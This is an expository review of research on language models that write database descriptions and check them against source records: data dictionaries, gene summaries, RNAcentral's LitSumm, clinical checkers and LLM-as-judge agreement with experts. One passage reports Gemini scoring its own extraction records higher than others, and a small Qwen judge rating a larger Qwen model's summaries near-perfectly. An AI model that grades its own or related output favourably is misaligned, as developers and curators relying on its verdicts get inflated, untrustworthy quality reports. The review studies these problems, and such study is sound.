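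Wretblad and colleagues let models reply that there was not enough information to describe a database column, but only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ever did. It declined to describe 29 of the 235 ambiguous or impossible columns, as well as 25 that the annotators considered explainable.

In *DataAtlas*, Giancotti, Fani and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a *data dictionary*, a list explaining every column in a dataset. The system gives a language model each column's name, data type, statistics and some sample values. The official dictionary for one set of organ-donation records explains a column as "Anonymized OPO ID". GPT-4 expanded "OPO" to "Organ Procurement Organization", which is much more helpful to a newcomer.

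A domain expert reviewed 21 columns from each of three clinical datasets and found no unsupported detail in most descriptions. The errors were mainly over-interpretations of three kinds:

- The model assumed the wrong setting, for example intensive care when the data covered the whole hospital.
- It misread a physical quantity, for example by guessing the wrong unit for temperature.
- It confused related measurements, such as oxygen saturation estimated by a sensor on the skin (SpO2) and saturation measured in arterial blood (SaO2).

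These errors are easy to miss because each is a reasonable guess. Giancotti and colleagues warn that a model's prior knowledge may override the sample values, and one of the descriptions they showcase as a success contains such an error. The column "Patient/ICU stay/ICU day" has values such as 5257/1/2, meaning patient 5257, stay 1, day 2. The model described the column as a timestamp, probably because the slashes make the values look like dates.

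They also had GPT-4o compare the official column descriptions with those GPT-4 generated, and it preferred GPT-4's for 95% of the columns in one dataset and 47% in another. These figures deserve little weight, because Wretblad and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of column descriptions agreed poorly with those of human annotators. A more convincing, practical test had a model turn 25 plain-English questions into database queries. It got 52% right when it had only the column names and structure, and 88% when it also had the generated dictionary.

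Wretblad and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,534 questions. All six models they tested wrote their most accurate queries with descriptions by Qwen2, a model from Alibaba, even though the annotators had marked many of these descriptions as containing "superfluous" information, meaning correct but unnecessary details. GPT-4o scored 30.1% without descriptions, 33.3% with the hand-corrected reference descriptions and 36.8% with Qwen2's.

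This is good evidence that extra detail can be useful even when experts consider it redundant. It doesn't show that details from outside the database help, because the annotators called anything beyond the reference description "superfluous". Some of the extra detail may have come from the sample rows that Qwen2 received. Wretblad and colleagues have not yet identified which details helped.

*M³-20M* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies much more heavily on the model's memory. GPT-3.5 described 1,073,845 of the dataset's molecules, given only a line of symbols that encodes each molecule's structure. These molecules either had no property values in PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, or were missing from it. The prompt included instructions to use "extensive knowledge" and cover any known applications, but also to use only what could be inferred from the structure. These instructions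 conflict, because a structure does not record what people use a molecule for. Molecules with so little in PubChem are also unlikely to have well-known uses, so GPT-3.5 was likely to guess.

Six chemistry students scored 12,000 descriptions on a 10-point scale, and 98.8% passed with a score above 5. Accuracy was worth only five points, and another four were for effectiveness and breadth, including reactivity and potential applications. A description with several small errors could therefore pass by covering many topics, and descriptions lost points if they covered only the structure.

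### Curated annotations against the model's memory

*Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* (Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a model's own knowledge with information from curators. Biologists often finish an experiment with a list of genes and want to know which functions those genes share. The standard method tests whether any Gene Ontology terms occur in the list more often than expected by chance. The paper's method, SPINDOCTOR, gives the list to a language model and asks which functions the genes share.

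The model received the genes' curated annotations written out as sentences, short summaries by curators, or only the gene names. When given only the names, it had to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows GPT-3.5's results for lists of up to 75 genes, for which less of the supplied text had to be truncated in the prompt.

| Information supplied | Terms confirmed by the standard method | Lists for which it found the top term | Unannotated terms per list |
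|---|---|---|---|
| Gene names only | 57% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Curators' summaries | 60% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Curated annotations | 61% | 34% | 0.12 |

An unannotated term is one that the Gene Ontology does not link to any gene in the list. Supplying the annotations reduced the number of unannotated terms by almost two thirds and made GPT-3.5 much better at finding the most significant term. The share of confirmed terms hardly changed, perhaps because the training data already contained many copies of the annotations. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger difference in a similar comparison on 56 gene sets, with 56% of terms confirmed without the annotations and 69% with them.

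GPT-3.5's answers were also unstable. Joachimiak and colleagues changed the marker at the end of the prompt from three hash signs to three equals signs, which should make no difference. The old and new lists of terms overlapped by only 12% on average when the model used only its own knowledge, and by 16% when it was given the annotations. A curator who approves one list therefore learns little about the next.

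In another experiment, they paired genes involved in breaking down sugar with descriptions of unrelated genes. GPT-3.5 summarised the false descriptions without using its knowledge of the gene names. Clear source text can evidently outweigh the model's memory, so the danger may be greatest where the source is vague or lacks the information, as with many columns in the clinical datasets.

Joachimiak and colleagues examined all of GPT-3.5's unannotated terms and found no outright inventions among them. Their standard was lenient: a term passed if it reasonably described any one gene in the list. For example, they accepted "glucose transmembrane transporter activity" because one gene's protein carries glucose-6-phosphate, although they acknowledge that this is formally a different molecule from glucose. The Gene Ontology had withdrawn some of the other terms, which GPT-3.5 had probably learned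 from older copies. The model's output also included invented statistical significance values.

### Is a true addition an error?

One argument for letting models add information is that databases are incomplete. If a model correctly describes a gene's function before any curator has recorded it, counting that as an error penalises the model for a gap in the database. Strict faithfulness to the record can also produce useless text. For example, the official dictionary for one of the clinical datasets explains the column "ethnicity" only with the word "ethnicity".

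But somebody has to check each addition, which usually means finding a source, and once a curator cites that source the statement is traceable. So most true but untraceable statements are ones that nobody has finished checking. The check matters because curators may have removed the missing fact from the record, as they did with the withdrawn Gene Ontology terms.

Traceability also matters after curators have checked a statement. Wood and colleagues describe how curators link each recorded fact to its evidence and a publication, so if later research overturns the publication, they can find the facts that depend on it. They can't do this for a sentence a model wrote from memory, even if it was true at the time.

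It makes sense, then, to treat an untraceable statement as unfinished rather than wrong. Graders should count such statements separately from false ones, and the decision to publish them should depend on who will use the text. Some background helps a student who wants to know roughly what a protein family does, and one wrong detail does little harm, but a biologist planning an experiment around that detail needs its source.

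Added details call for more caution in training sets, where the model being trained can't distinguish them from curated facts, than in descriptions given to a model as background for another task. In the database queries, which used descriptions as background, the extra detail improved the results.

Labels can also get lost when people reuse the text. Wood and colleagues call curated databases the "definitive ground truth" for training AI systems in biology, but anyone who copies InterPro's AI-generated descriptions without the AI tag presents unreviewed text as curated.

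### Marking each addition

One compromise is to keep the model's additions and mark each one. The model could write one paragraph from the record and a separate paragraph of background, or a checking step could label each statement. GeneAgent, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses a checking step in which GPT-4 compares its own claims about genes with curated databases and labels each as supported, partially supported, refuted or unknown. Of 15,848 claims, it labelled 84% as supported, 8% as refuted and 7% as unknown. Human reviewers checked a sample of 132 labels and agreed with 92% of them.

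GeneAgent uses the labels to revise its own answers, but a database could also show them to readers. "Unknown" would cover plausible claims that have no source, which none of Carrami and Sharifzadeh's three grading labels fit. In a data dictionary, a note that the model had inferred the temperature unit would prompt users to check the unit. In M³-20M, nearly every sentence about a molecule's applications would carry a mark, and anyone who wanted only the structural facts could delete the marked sentences.

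Marks work less well for generalisations. A claim that the RBM25 family regulates cell death would probably count as supported, because the input lists this function for two of the three proteins. A checker that looks for matching facts could easily miss that the model has extended the function to the rest of the family.

The labels will also contain mistakes. If each of InterPro's 5,491 descriptions had five statements, a checker with an 8% error rate would mislabel about 2,200 statements. Even so, the labels would help curators decide where to start. They could skim the statements labeled as matching Swiss-Prot and spend most of their time on those labeled as coming from GPT-4's memory.

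## Checking each statement against the source after writing

Instructions make unsupported statements less likely but don't prevent them. Lee and colleagues told Qwen not to infer or elaborate, but about 10% of the claims in its captions still had no basis in the source. Curators could correct such claims, but there are too few curators to read every text. A third approach is to compare each statement with the source after the model writes it. A model that fails to write a faithful summary may still be able to judge whether the source supports a single sentence, because that is a much narrower task.

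Checking after writing works with any model and any prompt, and developers can delete a statement that fails while keeping the rest of the text. The results also give a rough estimate of how often the model makes unsupported claims, which developers can't get from the prompt alone. But the checker is usually another language model, or even the one that wrote the text, and it makes mistakes too.

### How LitSumm writes and checks a summary

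RNAcentral is the main database of non-coding RNA, which cells generally don't translate into protein. Its entries had no summaries until its developers built a tool to write them. *LitSumm* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool produced summaries for 4,618 RNAs. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives sentences that mention the RNA by name, taken from open-access research papers rather than database fields. An RNA needs at least five such sentences to qualify, and the prompt has room for about 1,900 words of them. For most of the 1,704 RNAs with too many sentences to fit, a program groups similar sentences and picks some from each group.

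In LitSumm's first prompt, Green and colleagues ask the model for a summary with references and forbid it to use "external sources". They accept that a fact from the model's memory could be accurate, but exclude such facts because nobody could trace their source. The ban is much like the one for Pika-DS, and LitSumm adds checks to it.

Five automated checks then look at the references:

- The summary needs at least one reference for every two sentences.
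- Each reference must be an identifier from PubMed Central, an open archive of papers.
- Each identifier must occur in the source sentences, which exposes invented ones.
- References should usually come at the end of the sentence they support, so that the model can't collect them all at the end of the summary.
- No single citation may hold more than half of the references.

If a summary fails, GPT-4 receives a prompt written for that kind of fault and tries again, up to a limit of four attempts.

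GPT-4 then checks the content. It receives the summary as a list of bullets, along with the original sentences, and is asked to label each bullet true or false according to those sentences, find the supporting passage and explain its verdict. If it labels any bullet false, the summary and the explanations go back to GPT-4 with an instruction to correct the text. The references then go through a final check. The whole process took an average of 29 seconds and cost an average of five cents per summary.

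For an RNA called CTBP1-DT, GPT-4 accepted two of the four bullets in the output. It correctly rejected a suggestion that the protein ETV5 adjusts the level of CTBP1-DT in response to DNA damage, because the source linked ETV5 to CTBP1-DT but not to DNA damage. It also rejected a claim about how DNA damage increases the translation of CTBP1-DT, because the source mentioned only the translation of "DDUP". That rejection was probably a mistake, because DDUP is a small protein that cells make from CTBP1-DT, even though databases class the RNA as non-coding. The final summary contains neither statement, so the check seems to have removed a true claim along with an unsupported one.

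### What the self-check found

| Check | Summaries with problems | Share of these repaired | Passing in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 2.1% | 76% | 99.5% |
| True or false | 17.3% | 51% | 91.5% |

GPT-4 followed the instructions on references almost perfectly. But when it later checked the summaries against the source, it flagged at least one statement as unsupported in about one summary in six. It repaired about half of these summaries, and the remaining 392 never passed the check.

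Green and colleagues write that RNAcentral keeps summaries with unresolved problems but doesn't display them. But they also report that 4,602 of the 4,605 RNA sequences covered have a summary on the website, although only 4,226 summaries passed the self-check. Unless many sequences share a summary, the website probably displays some that failed.

### Four raters and a professional curator

Green and colleagues had four co-authors rate the quality of a random sample of 50 finished summaries, with the source sentences beside each one. The raters had to ignore their own knowledge and the rest of the papers. This tests faithfulness better than InterPro's comparison of descriptions, in which the curators never saw the Swiss-Prot material.

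*LitSumm* rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that every statement was true and referenced and the text read well. A 4 allowed faults such as poor flow but no misleading statements, and a 3 allowed one minor misleading or incorrect statement. A 2 meant up to two such statements or one serious error, and a 1 meant several serious problems.

Green and colleagues report that 94% of the summaries earned good or excellent ratings. The scores of the individual raters look less favourable:

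| Rater | Summaries rated | Scored below 3 | Scored below 3 for false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional curator | 50 | 9 | 9 |
| Second rater, also experienced in RNA science | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| Third rater, less experienced | 50 | 7 | 3 |
| Specialist in microRNA | 21 | 3 | 1 |

The three raters who read all 50 summaries gave 21 of their 150 scores below 3 (14%), so the 94% can't be a share of individual scores. It probably comes from averaging the scores for each summary, which can hide a serious objection. For example, a summary with scores of 2, 4 and 5 averages 3.7, even though one rater considered it inadequate.

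The curator found false information in nine summaries, while the next two raters found it in three each. The curator may have noticed errors that the others missed, or may have counted as false some inferences that the others accepted. The published counts don't show which summaries each rater marked down, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Experience alone doesn't explain the gap, since the second rater also knew the field well. The true number of summaries with an error could be higher than nine, because a summary with one minor mistake could still score 3.

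The curator's standard is more relevant for a database. If the curator's 18% held for the full set, nearly one in five finished summaries would contain false information, even though 91.5% had passed the self-check. The sample is small, and Green and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest in rating their own tool's output, so both the 94% and the 18% should be treated as approximate.

### Errors that pass the check

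Most of the summaries that raters found inadequate either combined facts from several papers badly or attached a reference to the wrong statement. The automated checks don't catch wrongly attached references because they confirm only that a reference exists and is in the right place, not that the paper supports the sentence. A reader who follows such a reference finds a real paper about the right RNA and may assume that the evidence is somewhere in it.

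Badly combined facts are harder to detect because the source gives them indirect support. In the rejected claim about ETV5 and DNA damage, for example, the source mentioned both but did not link them. GPT-4 detected that error, but Green and colleagues conclude that their check is not effective against incorrect inferences that the source seems to support. They suspect that the way they select sentences makes this worse. A sentence taken out of its paper loses its context, and the model may join it to another about a different experiment or disease. They advise against relying on grouped sentences alone to build the source for a summary.

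The model also filled in missing background. One set of source sentences used the abbreviation "DFU" without defining it, and GPT-4 expanded it to "Diabetic Foot Ulcer", although the sentences didn't mention diabetes, feet or ulcers. The expansion may well be right, since it is a common medical meaning of the abbreviation, but nobody could confirm it from the source. A checker that has learned the same meaning is likely to treat "DFU" as a match and pass the statement. This can happen whenever a model checks its own work, because whatever led it to write a statement can also lead it to accept the statement.

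The correction step can also add errors. When GPT-4 explains why a bullet is false, it may invent a fact and then add that fact to the summary when it applies its own feedback. Green and colleagues call this "feedback hallucination" and expect it to become a bigger problem as models get better at reasoning. They don't report how often it happened. One precaution would be to allow only deletions at this stage, which can't introduce new facts, but the summaries would lose statements that a small correction could have saved.

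RNAcentral displays the summaries with a warning about AI-generated content and a link for feedback. *RNAcentral in 2026* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a second version, due in mid-2026, that first sorts the papers and drops those that mention an RNA only in passing. This should leave fewer sentences that indirectly support a wrong claim, which is probably more effective than relying on the checker to catch the claim later.

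### Grades instead of true and false

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) checks hospital discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay and treatment, against the patient's own records. Its four grades separate statements that the source makes directly, statements that the checker inferred, statements that the source doesn't mention and statements that it contradicts. A true-or-false verdict can merge the first two as "true" and the last two as "false". The last column below shows how the grades would apply to the alanine racemase text from Pika-DS.

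| Grade | Meaning | Example from a hospital | Alanine racemase |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record states it | A diagnosis that matches the diagnostic code | The cofactor is pyridoxal 5'-phosphate |
| E2 | The record implies it | The patient has diabetes (the record lists long-term metformin) | The protein is an enzyme (the record gives a reaction number) |
| E3 | The record has no support for it | An appendectomy that appears nowhere in the record | The enzyme occurs in various bacteria |
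| E4 | The record contradicts it | Aspirin 325 mg, where the record has 81 mg | The phylum Pseudomonadota is part of the class Gammaproteobacteria |

The E2 grade covers many of the indirect inferences that caused problems in LitSumm. Inferring diabetes from a metformin prescription is reasonable because metformin is mainly a diabetes drug, but the inference could still be wrong because doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions. CuraView lets E2 statements pass, but a database could instead send them to a curator with the evidence behind the inference.

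To assign a grade, CuraView first turns the patient's diagnoses, medications, test results and other data into a network of linked facts. For each sentence of the summary, it retrieves the 20 most relevant items and their immediate neighbours in the network. A language model compares the sentence with this evidence. If the two conflict, the grade is E4. Otherwise, it depends on how strongly the evidence supports the sentence and whether that support is explicit. The program also checks the model's answer for consistency. For example, an E4 verdict must cite the conflicting record, and a sentence the model considers sound can't be graded E3 or E4. If an answer breaks these rules, the model gets up to three more attempts.

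Ye and colleagues tested the system by having a language model plant errors in real summaries, for instance by changing pneumonia to tuberculosis. The checker had to find the altered sentences among 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. The best checker, a small Qwen model that they had trained on similar errors, found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its E4 alarms were correct. Without the extra training, the same model found only 43% of the contradictions.

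The checker was much weaker at recognising invented facts, with an F1 score of 0.11, compared with 0.59 for medication errors. Part of this gap may come from sentences that it flagged but misclassified. This weakness matters because invented facts seem to be the most common error in practice. Ye and colleagues also ran the checker on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, with no planted errors. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts, though no doctor confirmed these verdicts. The planted errors were mostly contradictions, so the 90.9% mostly reflects a type of error that Meditron-7B seldom made.

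Some of the flagged sentences may also have been correct. In one test case, CuraView gave an E3 to a statement that a patient had received an intravenous infusion, because the procedure records didn't list one. The patient had received it, as the discharge instructions implied. An E3 shows that a statement needs a source, but it's weak evidence that the statement is false. Correct statements about proteins could be flagged in the same way when a field in the record is blank.

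### Checking against other databases

GeneAgent, built by Wang and colleagues, checks its claims about genes against evidence outside the material it started from. It works in four stages. GPT-4 first proposes a name for the biological process that a set of genes shares and writes an explanation. A checking program then extracts individual claims, uses the gene names in them to look up curated functions in 18 databases, and writes a report with a verdict on each claim. GPT-4 revises its text using the report. The program checks the process name before the explanation, and a final stage combines the reports into the finished answer.

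In the version published in 2025, Wang and colleagues found GeneAgent consistently more accurate than GPT-4 alone on 1,106 gene sets. The gain makes sense because the databases give the model information it may never have learned or may remember incorrectly. LitSumm's self-check adds no new information, since it only has GPT-4 reread the same sentences.

However, looking up claims elsewhere tests whether a statement is factual, not whether it is faithful to the record. The claim that alanine racemase occurs in various bacteria would pass a check against the research literature but fail one against the protein's fields. For a summary on a database page, passing the literature check may be enough, provided the page cites the evidence that the checker found. The claim should still be removed from a training set like Pika-DS, whose developers wanted only properties that a model could infer from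 the sequence.

Outside evidence can also expose mistakes in the source, such as the wrong unit for alanine racemase's mass. A program that looked up the mass in UniProt would find the difference. But if the mistake is in the database, a checker that consults the same database will mark it as correct.

### Entailment models, an early checker for fields

In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) automatically checked text against fields using an *entailment model*, a program trained to determine whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Because such a model takes sentences as input, they first used a template to turn each field into a simple sentence.

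In one example, two fields record that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The method first checks whether each field follows from the text. The location does, with a probability of 97%, but the fact that Blue Spice is a pub doesn't, so the text has omitted it. The method then checks whether the text follows from the fields. It doesn't, because the claim about children isn't in either field. The first check identifies which field is missing, but the second covers the whole text at once and doesn't show which words are unsupported.

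On restaurant descriptions, Dušek and Kasner's checker agreed with a program written specially for that data in 93% of cases. On more varied texts about people, places and other subjects, it agreed with human raters in just over 75%. Dušek and Kasner then re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged that the checker had been right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the others. For example, the human raters had marked down some accurate texts for clumsy grammar.

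The checker's real mistakes often involved a small step of interpretation. It rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant that the data described as not family-friendly. Agreement on the restaurant data also fell from 93% to 87% when one all-purpose template replaced the eight handwritten ones. Many database fields are far more cryptic than a restaurant's price range, so the wording of the templates would matter at least as much there. Checking in both directions is still worth copying, because LitSumm and CuraView look only for unsupported statements and would pass a summary that left out half of its source.

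### How well language models agree with experts

LLM judges have largely taken over this work because they accept any kind of text and can explain their verdicts. Two studies from one research centre in Moscow tested them on medical summaries, apparently the same 180 in both. Six language models had each summarised the records of 30 patients for a radiologist. Groups of three experts agreed on scores for each summary, including a yes-or-no verdict on whether it contained information that wasn't in the record.

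*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) used two language models as judges. In the 30 summaries by one of the models, experts found nine hallucinations, and each judge found only two of them. The judges flagged some invented details, but one missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C, a high fever, where the record had a normal 36.6 °C.

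In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared six judges with the experts and measured agreement using Kendall's W. W is 1 if two raters rank the summaries in the same order and 0 if their orders are exactly opposite, so two unrelated sets of scores give about 0.5. With 180 summaries, chance alone is unlikely to produce a W of about 0.59 or higher.

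The best judge reached a W of 0.76, a moderate level of agreement, when rating how relevant a summary was to the radiologist. On hallucinations, the six judges scored between 0.37 and 0.55, no better than chance. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, which can lower W, so scores below 0.5 don't mean the judges did worse than guessing. A more detailed explanation of the criterion in the prompt helped some judges and made others worse. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to search for hallucinations in medical texts.

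The examples include errors in both directions. One judge passed a summary with an invented claim that the patient abused alcohol. Another summary described a squamous cell carcinoma of the lung as non-small-cell lung cancer, and a judge marked this as unsupported, although squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer. A judge also wrongly reported that the record contained no chest X-ray from 4 April 2025.

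These results probably understate what LLM judges can do. All the judges were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and far stronger models existed by 2026. The judges also scored whole summaries instead of single statements, and Vasilev and colleagues found that theirs often confused one criterion with another. One flagged that a summary omitted a patient's age, which the record gave as 77, but deducted the points under grammar. Another flagged an unsupported mention of alcohol but counted it as redundancy. Checking one statement at a time makes this confusion less likely. GeneAgent checks each claim separately against database evidence, and human reviewers agreed with most of its labels.

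Larger models don't remove the problem, though. In *LeMat-Synth*, Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on the reverse task, reading materials science papers and filling in structured records of how to make each material. Experts scored 80 of these procedures from 1 to 5 on criteria such as completeness and accuracy, and the same four models acted as judges.

Lederbauer and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a judge gives the same scores as the experts and close to 0 if its scores are unrelated to theirs. Unlike W, it is also lower if a judge is consistently too generous or too harsh.

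| Judge | Agreement with experts | Average difference from experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.17 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.07 | +0.57 |

The experts' scores cover only about 20 papers per judge, so the order of the four judges is uncertain, but even the highest agreement figure is low. Judges and experts disagree partly about how much an error matters. One paper described growing a crystal by the floating-zone technique, but the record listed flux growth. Gemini missed the error and gave the record 4.9. Claude and Qwen caught it and gave 3.5, while DeepSeek gave 2.5. The human expert gave 4.5, so the judges that caught the error agreed less with the expert than the one that missed it. Low agreement can therefore reflect lenient experts as well as poor judges.

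The judges also disagreed about records without errors. Scores for one correct record ranged from 2.9 to 5.0 because DeepSeek deducted points for quantities that the paper itself didn't give. Gemini favoured records it had written, giving them an average of 4.80, compared with 3.52 for the others. The experts' scores justified only part of this gap. The other three judges showed no such preference. Vasilev and colleagues similarly found that a small Qwen model gave near-perfect scores to a larger Qwen model's summaries. These results are a reason to use different models for writing and checking, which LitSumm did not do.

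The judges were more reliable at comparing models than at scoring individual records. All four ranked Claude best at filling in records, as the experts did, but their rankings of the other models differed from the experts'. A developer choosing between two models can use a judge that is often wrong about single items, as long as its errors don't favour one of the models. Sometimes they can, and in one Czech study the choice of judge changed the result.

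Choosing which items to publish in a database requires correct verdicts on individual items. Lederbauer and colleagues found Claude too expensive for their full collection of 81,000 papers, so they used DeepSeek as the judge. DeepSeek's scores largely determined which 30,000 of the 58,000 extracted procedures went into a "high-quality" subset, with a cut-off at 3.25. DeepSeek had given the correct record with the missing quantities a 2.9, so that record would have fallen below the cut-off.

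## Letting a program write the facts

Checkers misjudge some statements, so the fourth approach tries to leave them less to check by having an ordinary program copy the facts from the record. The simplest tool is a *template*, a sentence with slots such as "The cofactor is {cofactor}". The program fills the slot with the field's contents. Because it contains no information about other proteins, it can't add a second cofactor or a plausible number that isn't in the record. The same record always produces the same sentence, and readers can trace each word to either the field or the template.

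But this guarantee covers only the values. Somebody still has to write the words around the slots, and those words make claims too. Projects differ in how much of that work they give to a language model, and a record with two fields is enough to compare them:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Cofactor | pyridoxal 5'-phosphate |
| Molecular function | alanine racemase activity |

### Templates written by hand

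*Mol-Instructions* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used templates to turn 20 kinds of UniProt annotation into 200,000 requests to design a protein, each paired with the sequence of an existing protein as the answer. The template for cofactors is "The protein must bind to {co-factor} in order to perform its enzymatic function." Filled in from the example record, it makes a correct and readable sentence.

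The molecular function template works less well. It begins "The protein must be able to", so the example record becomes "The protein must be able to alanine racemase activity." Free-text fields fit even worse, because the program inserts a curator's whole comment after "the protein need meet that". Fang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 vary the style of the templates, which may have fixed some of these sentences.

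Other templates also contain unsupported statements. In the metabolic pathway template, the requested protein works "with high efficiency and specificity", and in the active site template, the site is "highly conserved among related enzymes". Neither database field contains this information. A design request can include any requirement, but a model trained on these pairs learns to associate "high efficiency" with proteins whose efficiency may never have been measured.

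The Alliance of Genome Resources, a shared portal for databases on mice, yeast and other laboratory organisms, uses more careful templates. Kishore, Arnaboldi and colleagues report in *Automated generation of gene summaries at the Alliance of Genome Resources* (2020) that these templates had produced more than 121,000 gene summaries for seven species. The template for molecular function is the word "Exhibits" followed by the terms in the field, so the example record would give "Exhibits alanine racemase activity." If no experiment supports the term, the program writes "Predicted to exhibit" instead. The program always includes this hedge, which a language model might drop. It also rewrites all the summaries with each release, so they reflect corrections to the data.

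Long lists of facts are harder to summarize. The page for one yeast gene, *cdc2*, has over 600 distinct facts, according to Wood and colleagues. An earlier program at WormBase, a database on nematode worms, picked a few terms at random from long lists, and readers couldn't tell that anything was missing. The mouse database printed every term until many of its summaries were too long to be useful.

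The Alliance's program allows up to three terms in most categories. If a gene has more, the program looks for broader terms that cover many of the originals without being too vague, such as "pancreatic cancer" for several types of pancreatic tumour. The chosen terms cover between 71% and 84% of the originals on average, depending on the species. The wording also changes to "Exhibits several functions, including" to show that the list is incomplete. Kishore and colleagues acknowledge that a gene's key function can still be lost, because the program has no information about which function matters most.

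### Templates written by a model

A language model can be used only to write the templates, which a program then fills in from the records. Vejvar and Fujimoto (2023) tried this in *ASPIRO* with OpenAI models of the time. They represented data as *triples* of a subject, a relation and a value. The example record would give the triple "alanine racemase, cofactor, pyridoxal 5'-phosphate".

The model sees at most two triples for each relation and writes a reusable sentence template, such as "The cofactor of {subject} is {object}." A program checks that the template has exactly one slot for the subject, one for the object and no others. If it doesn't, the model is told what is wrong and tries again. In some setups, a further check compares the template's wording with the name of the relation, and a model rewrites templates that match poorly. In the best setup, a single retry with GPT-4 reduced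 the number of faulty templates from 94 to 24, out of 4,299.

A template can have the correct slots and still reverse the relationship between them. "{subject} is a cofactor of {object}" would pass the slot check but misidentify the enzyme as the cofactor, and the program would repeat this error for every enzyme in the database. Vejvar and Fujimoto acknowledge that only the model's general knowledge protects against such reversals. A person should therefore read the templates before anyone uses them, which is practical for a protein database with a few dozen fields.

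Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave the model more freedom by letting it write the text itself, with the option of putting a reference to a field where the value would go. A program then inserts the value and can show readers which field it came from. In a study with human readers, these links made checking easier. However, the model can still add unsupported claims in the words between the references.

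### Programs written by a model

Newer systems have a language model write a complete text generator in code. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2024), Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote about 113,000 small Python rules, each of which turned a particular combination of facts into text. Text from such a program can still contain unsupported facts. Experts graded 75 texts from each system and found unsupported facts in 13% of those produced by the rules, compared with 7% of those the same model wrote directly. The difference is only about five texts and could be due to chance.

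Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of these facts came from example texts that the model had invented, which the rules then reproduced, and others from coding mistakes. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, removed example texts from the process of writing the code. Their system gives language models different jobs:

1. One model invents test cases that use the relations in the data.
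2. Another designs the program, and a third writes its functions one at a time.
3. The system runs the program, and a model judges whether each text covers all the facts and adds nothing.
4. If a test fails, another model decides whether to rewrite particular functions or redesign the program.

The cycle ends when every test passes or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds. The finished programs average 168 lines and run without a language model. They can combine facts about the same subject, so the example record might become "Alanine racemase has alanine racemase activity and uses pyridoxal 5'-phosphate as a cofactor."

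Six language-technology experts graded texts for 100 sets of facts from WebNLG, a standard test collection. They compared a program written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with direct writing by Llama 3.3 70B:

| Texts with | GPT-4.1's program | Llama 3.3 writing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 0% | 5% |
| Minor errors, such as misspelt names | 0% | 7% |
| Missing facts | 6% | 6% |
| Poor grammar or readability | 19% | 22% |

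The program did well, but the comparison changes two things at once, since a different model wrote the program. An automated evaluation, with Llama 3.3 as the judge, also included a program that Llama 3.3 had written. The figures are the share of texts in which the judge found unsupported facts:

| Test data | GPT-4.1's program | Llama 3.3's program | Llama 3.3 writing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
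| WebNLG | 2.9% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| True facts | 3.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Facts about invented things | 3.6% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| True facts with the names swapped | 6.9% | 7.0% | 20.9% |

When both methods used the same model, the program did better only when swapped names made the data conflict with what the model had learned. A similar conflict arises in scientific databases whenever curators correct a fact that older papers still repeat. However, the judge may have exaggerated the effect, because it had learned the same facts as the model writing directly and could have marked sentences as unsupported when they matched the data but were false in reality.

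The programs also had trouble with unfamiliar input, such as new date formats, which caused errors in the three sets other than WebNLG. On the true facts, the judge rated 73% of the texts by GPT-4.1's program as grammatical, compared with 98% of Llama's.

However, the program needed 7 seconds on an ordinary processor for the whole WebNLG test, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card. Programs are also easy to inspect. Two software engineers took an average of 9.6 seconds to find the line of code behind a given word, and they fixed nearly all the missing facts in under five minutes each.

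### Stating a pattern and computing whether it holds

Templates restate what is in the fields. They can report that most of the enzymes in a table need a metal only if a programmer thought to look for that pattern. A language model can suggest such patterns, and code can then test them. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) calls this *executable verification*.

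GPT-5.5 created 100 tables on subjects such as healthcare and farming, with 15 rows each. Four open models each wrote 20 statements per table, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". The same model then wrote a Python function to test each statement. For this step it received the column names and the statements but not the values, so it couldn't write code to fit the answer. For a claim about "most people over 70", for example, the code has to select those people, count how many fit the description and check that they are more than half.

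| Model | Statements using only what is in the table | Statements the code found true | Agreement between code and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.0% | 87.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.5% | 93.8% | 97.5% |

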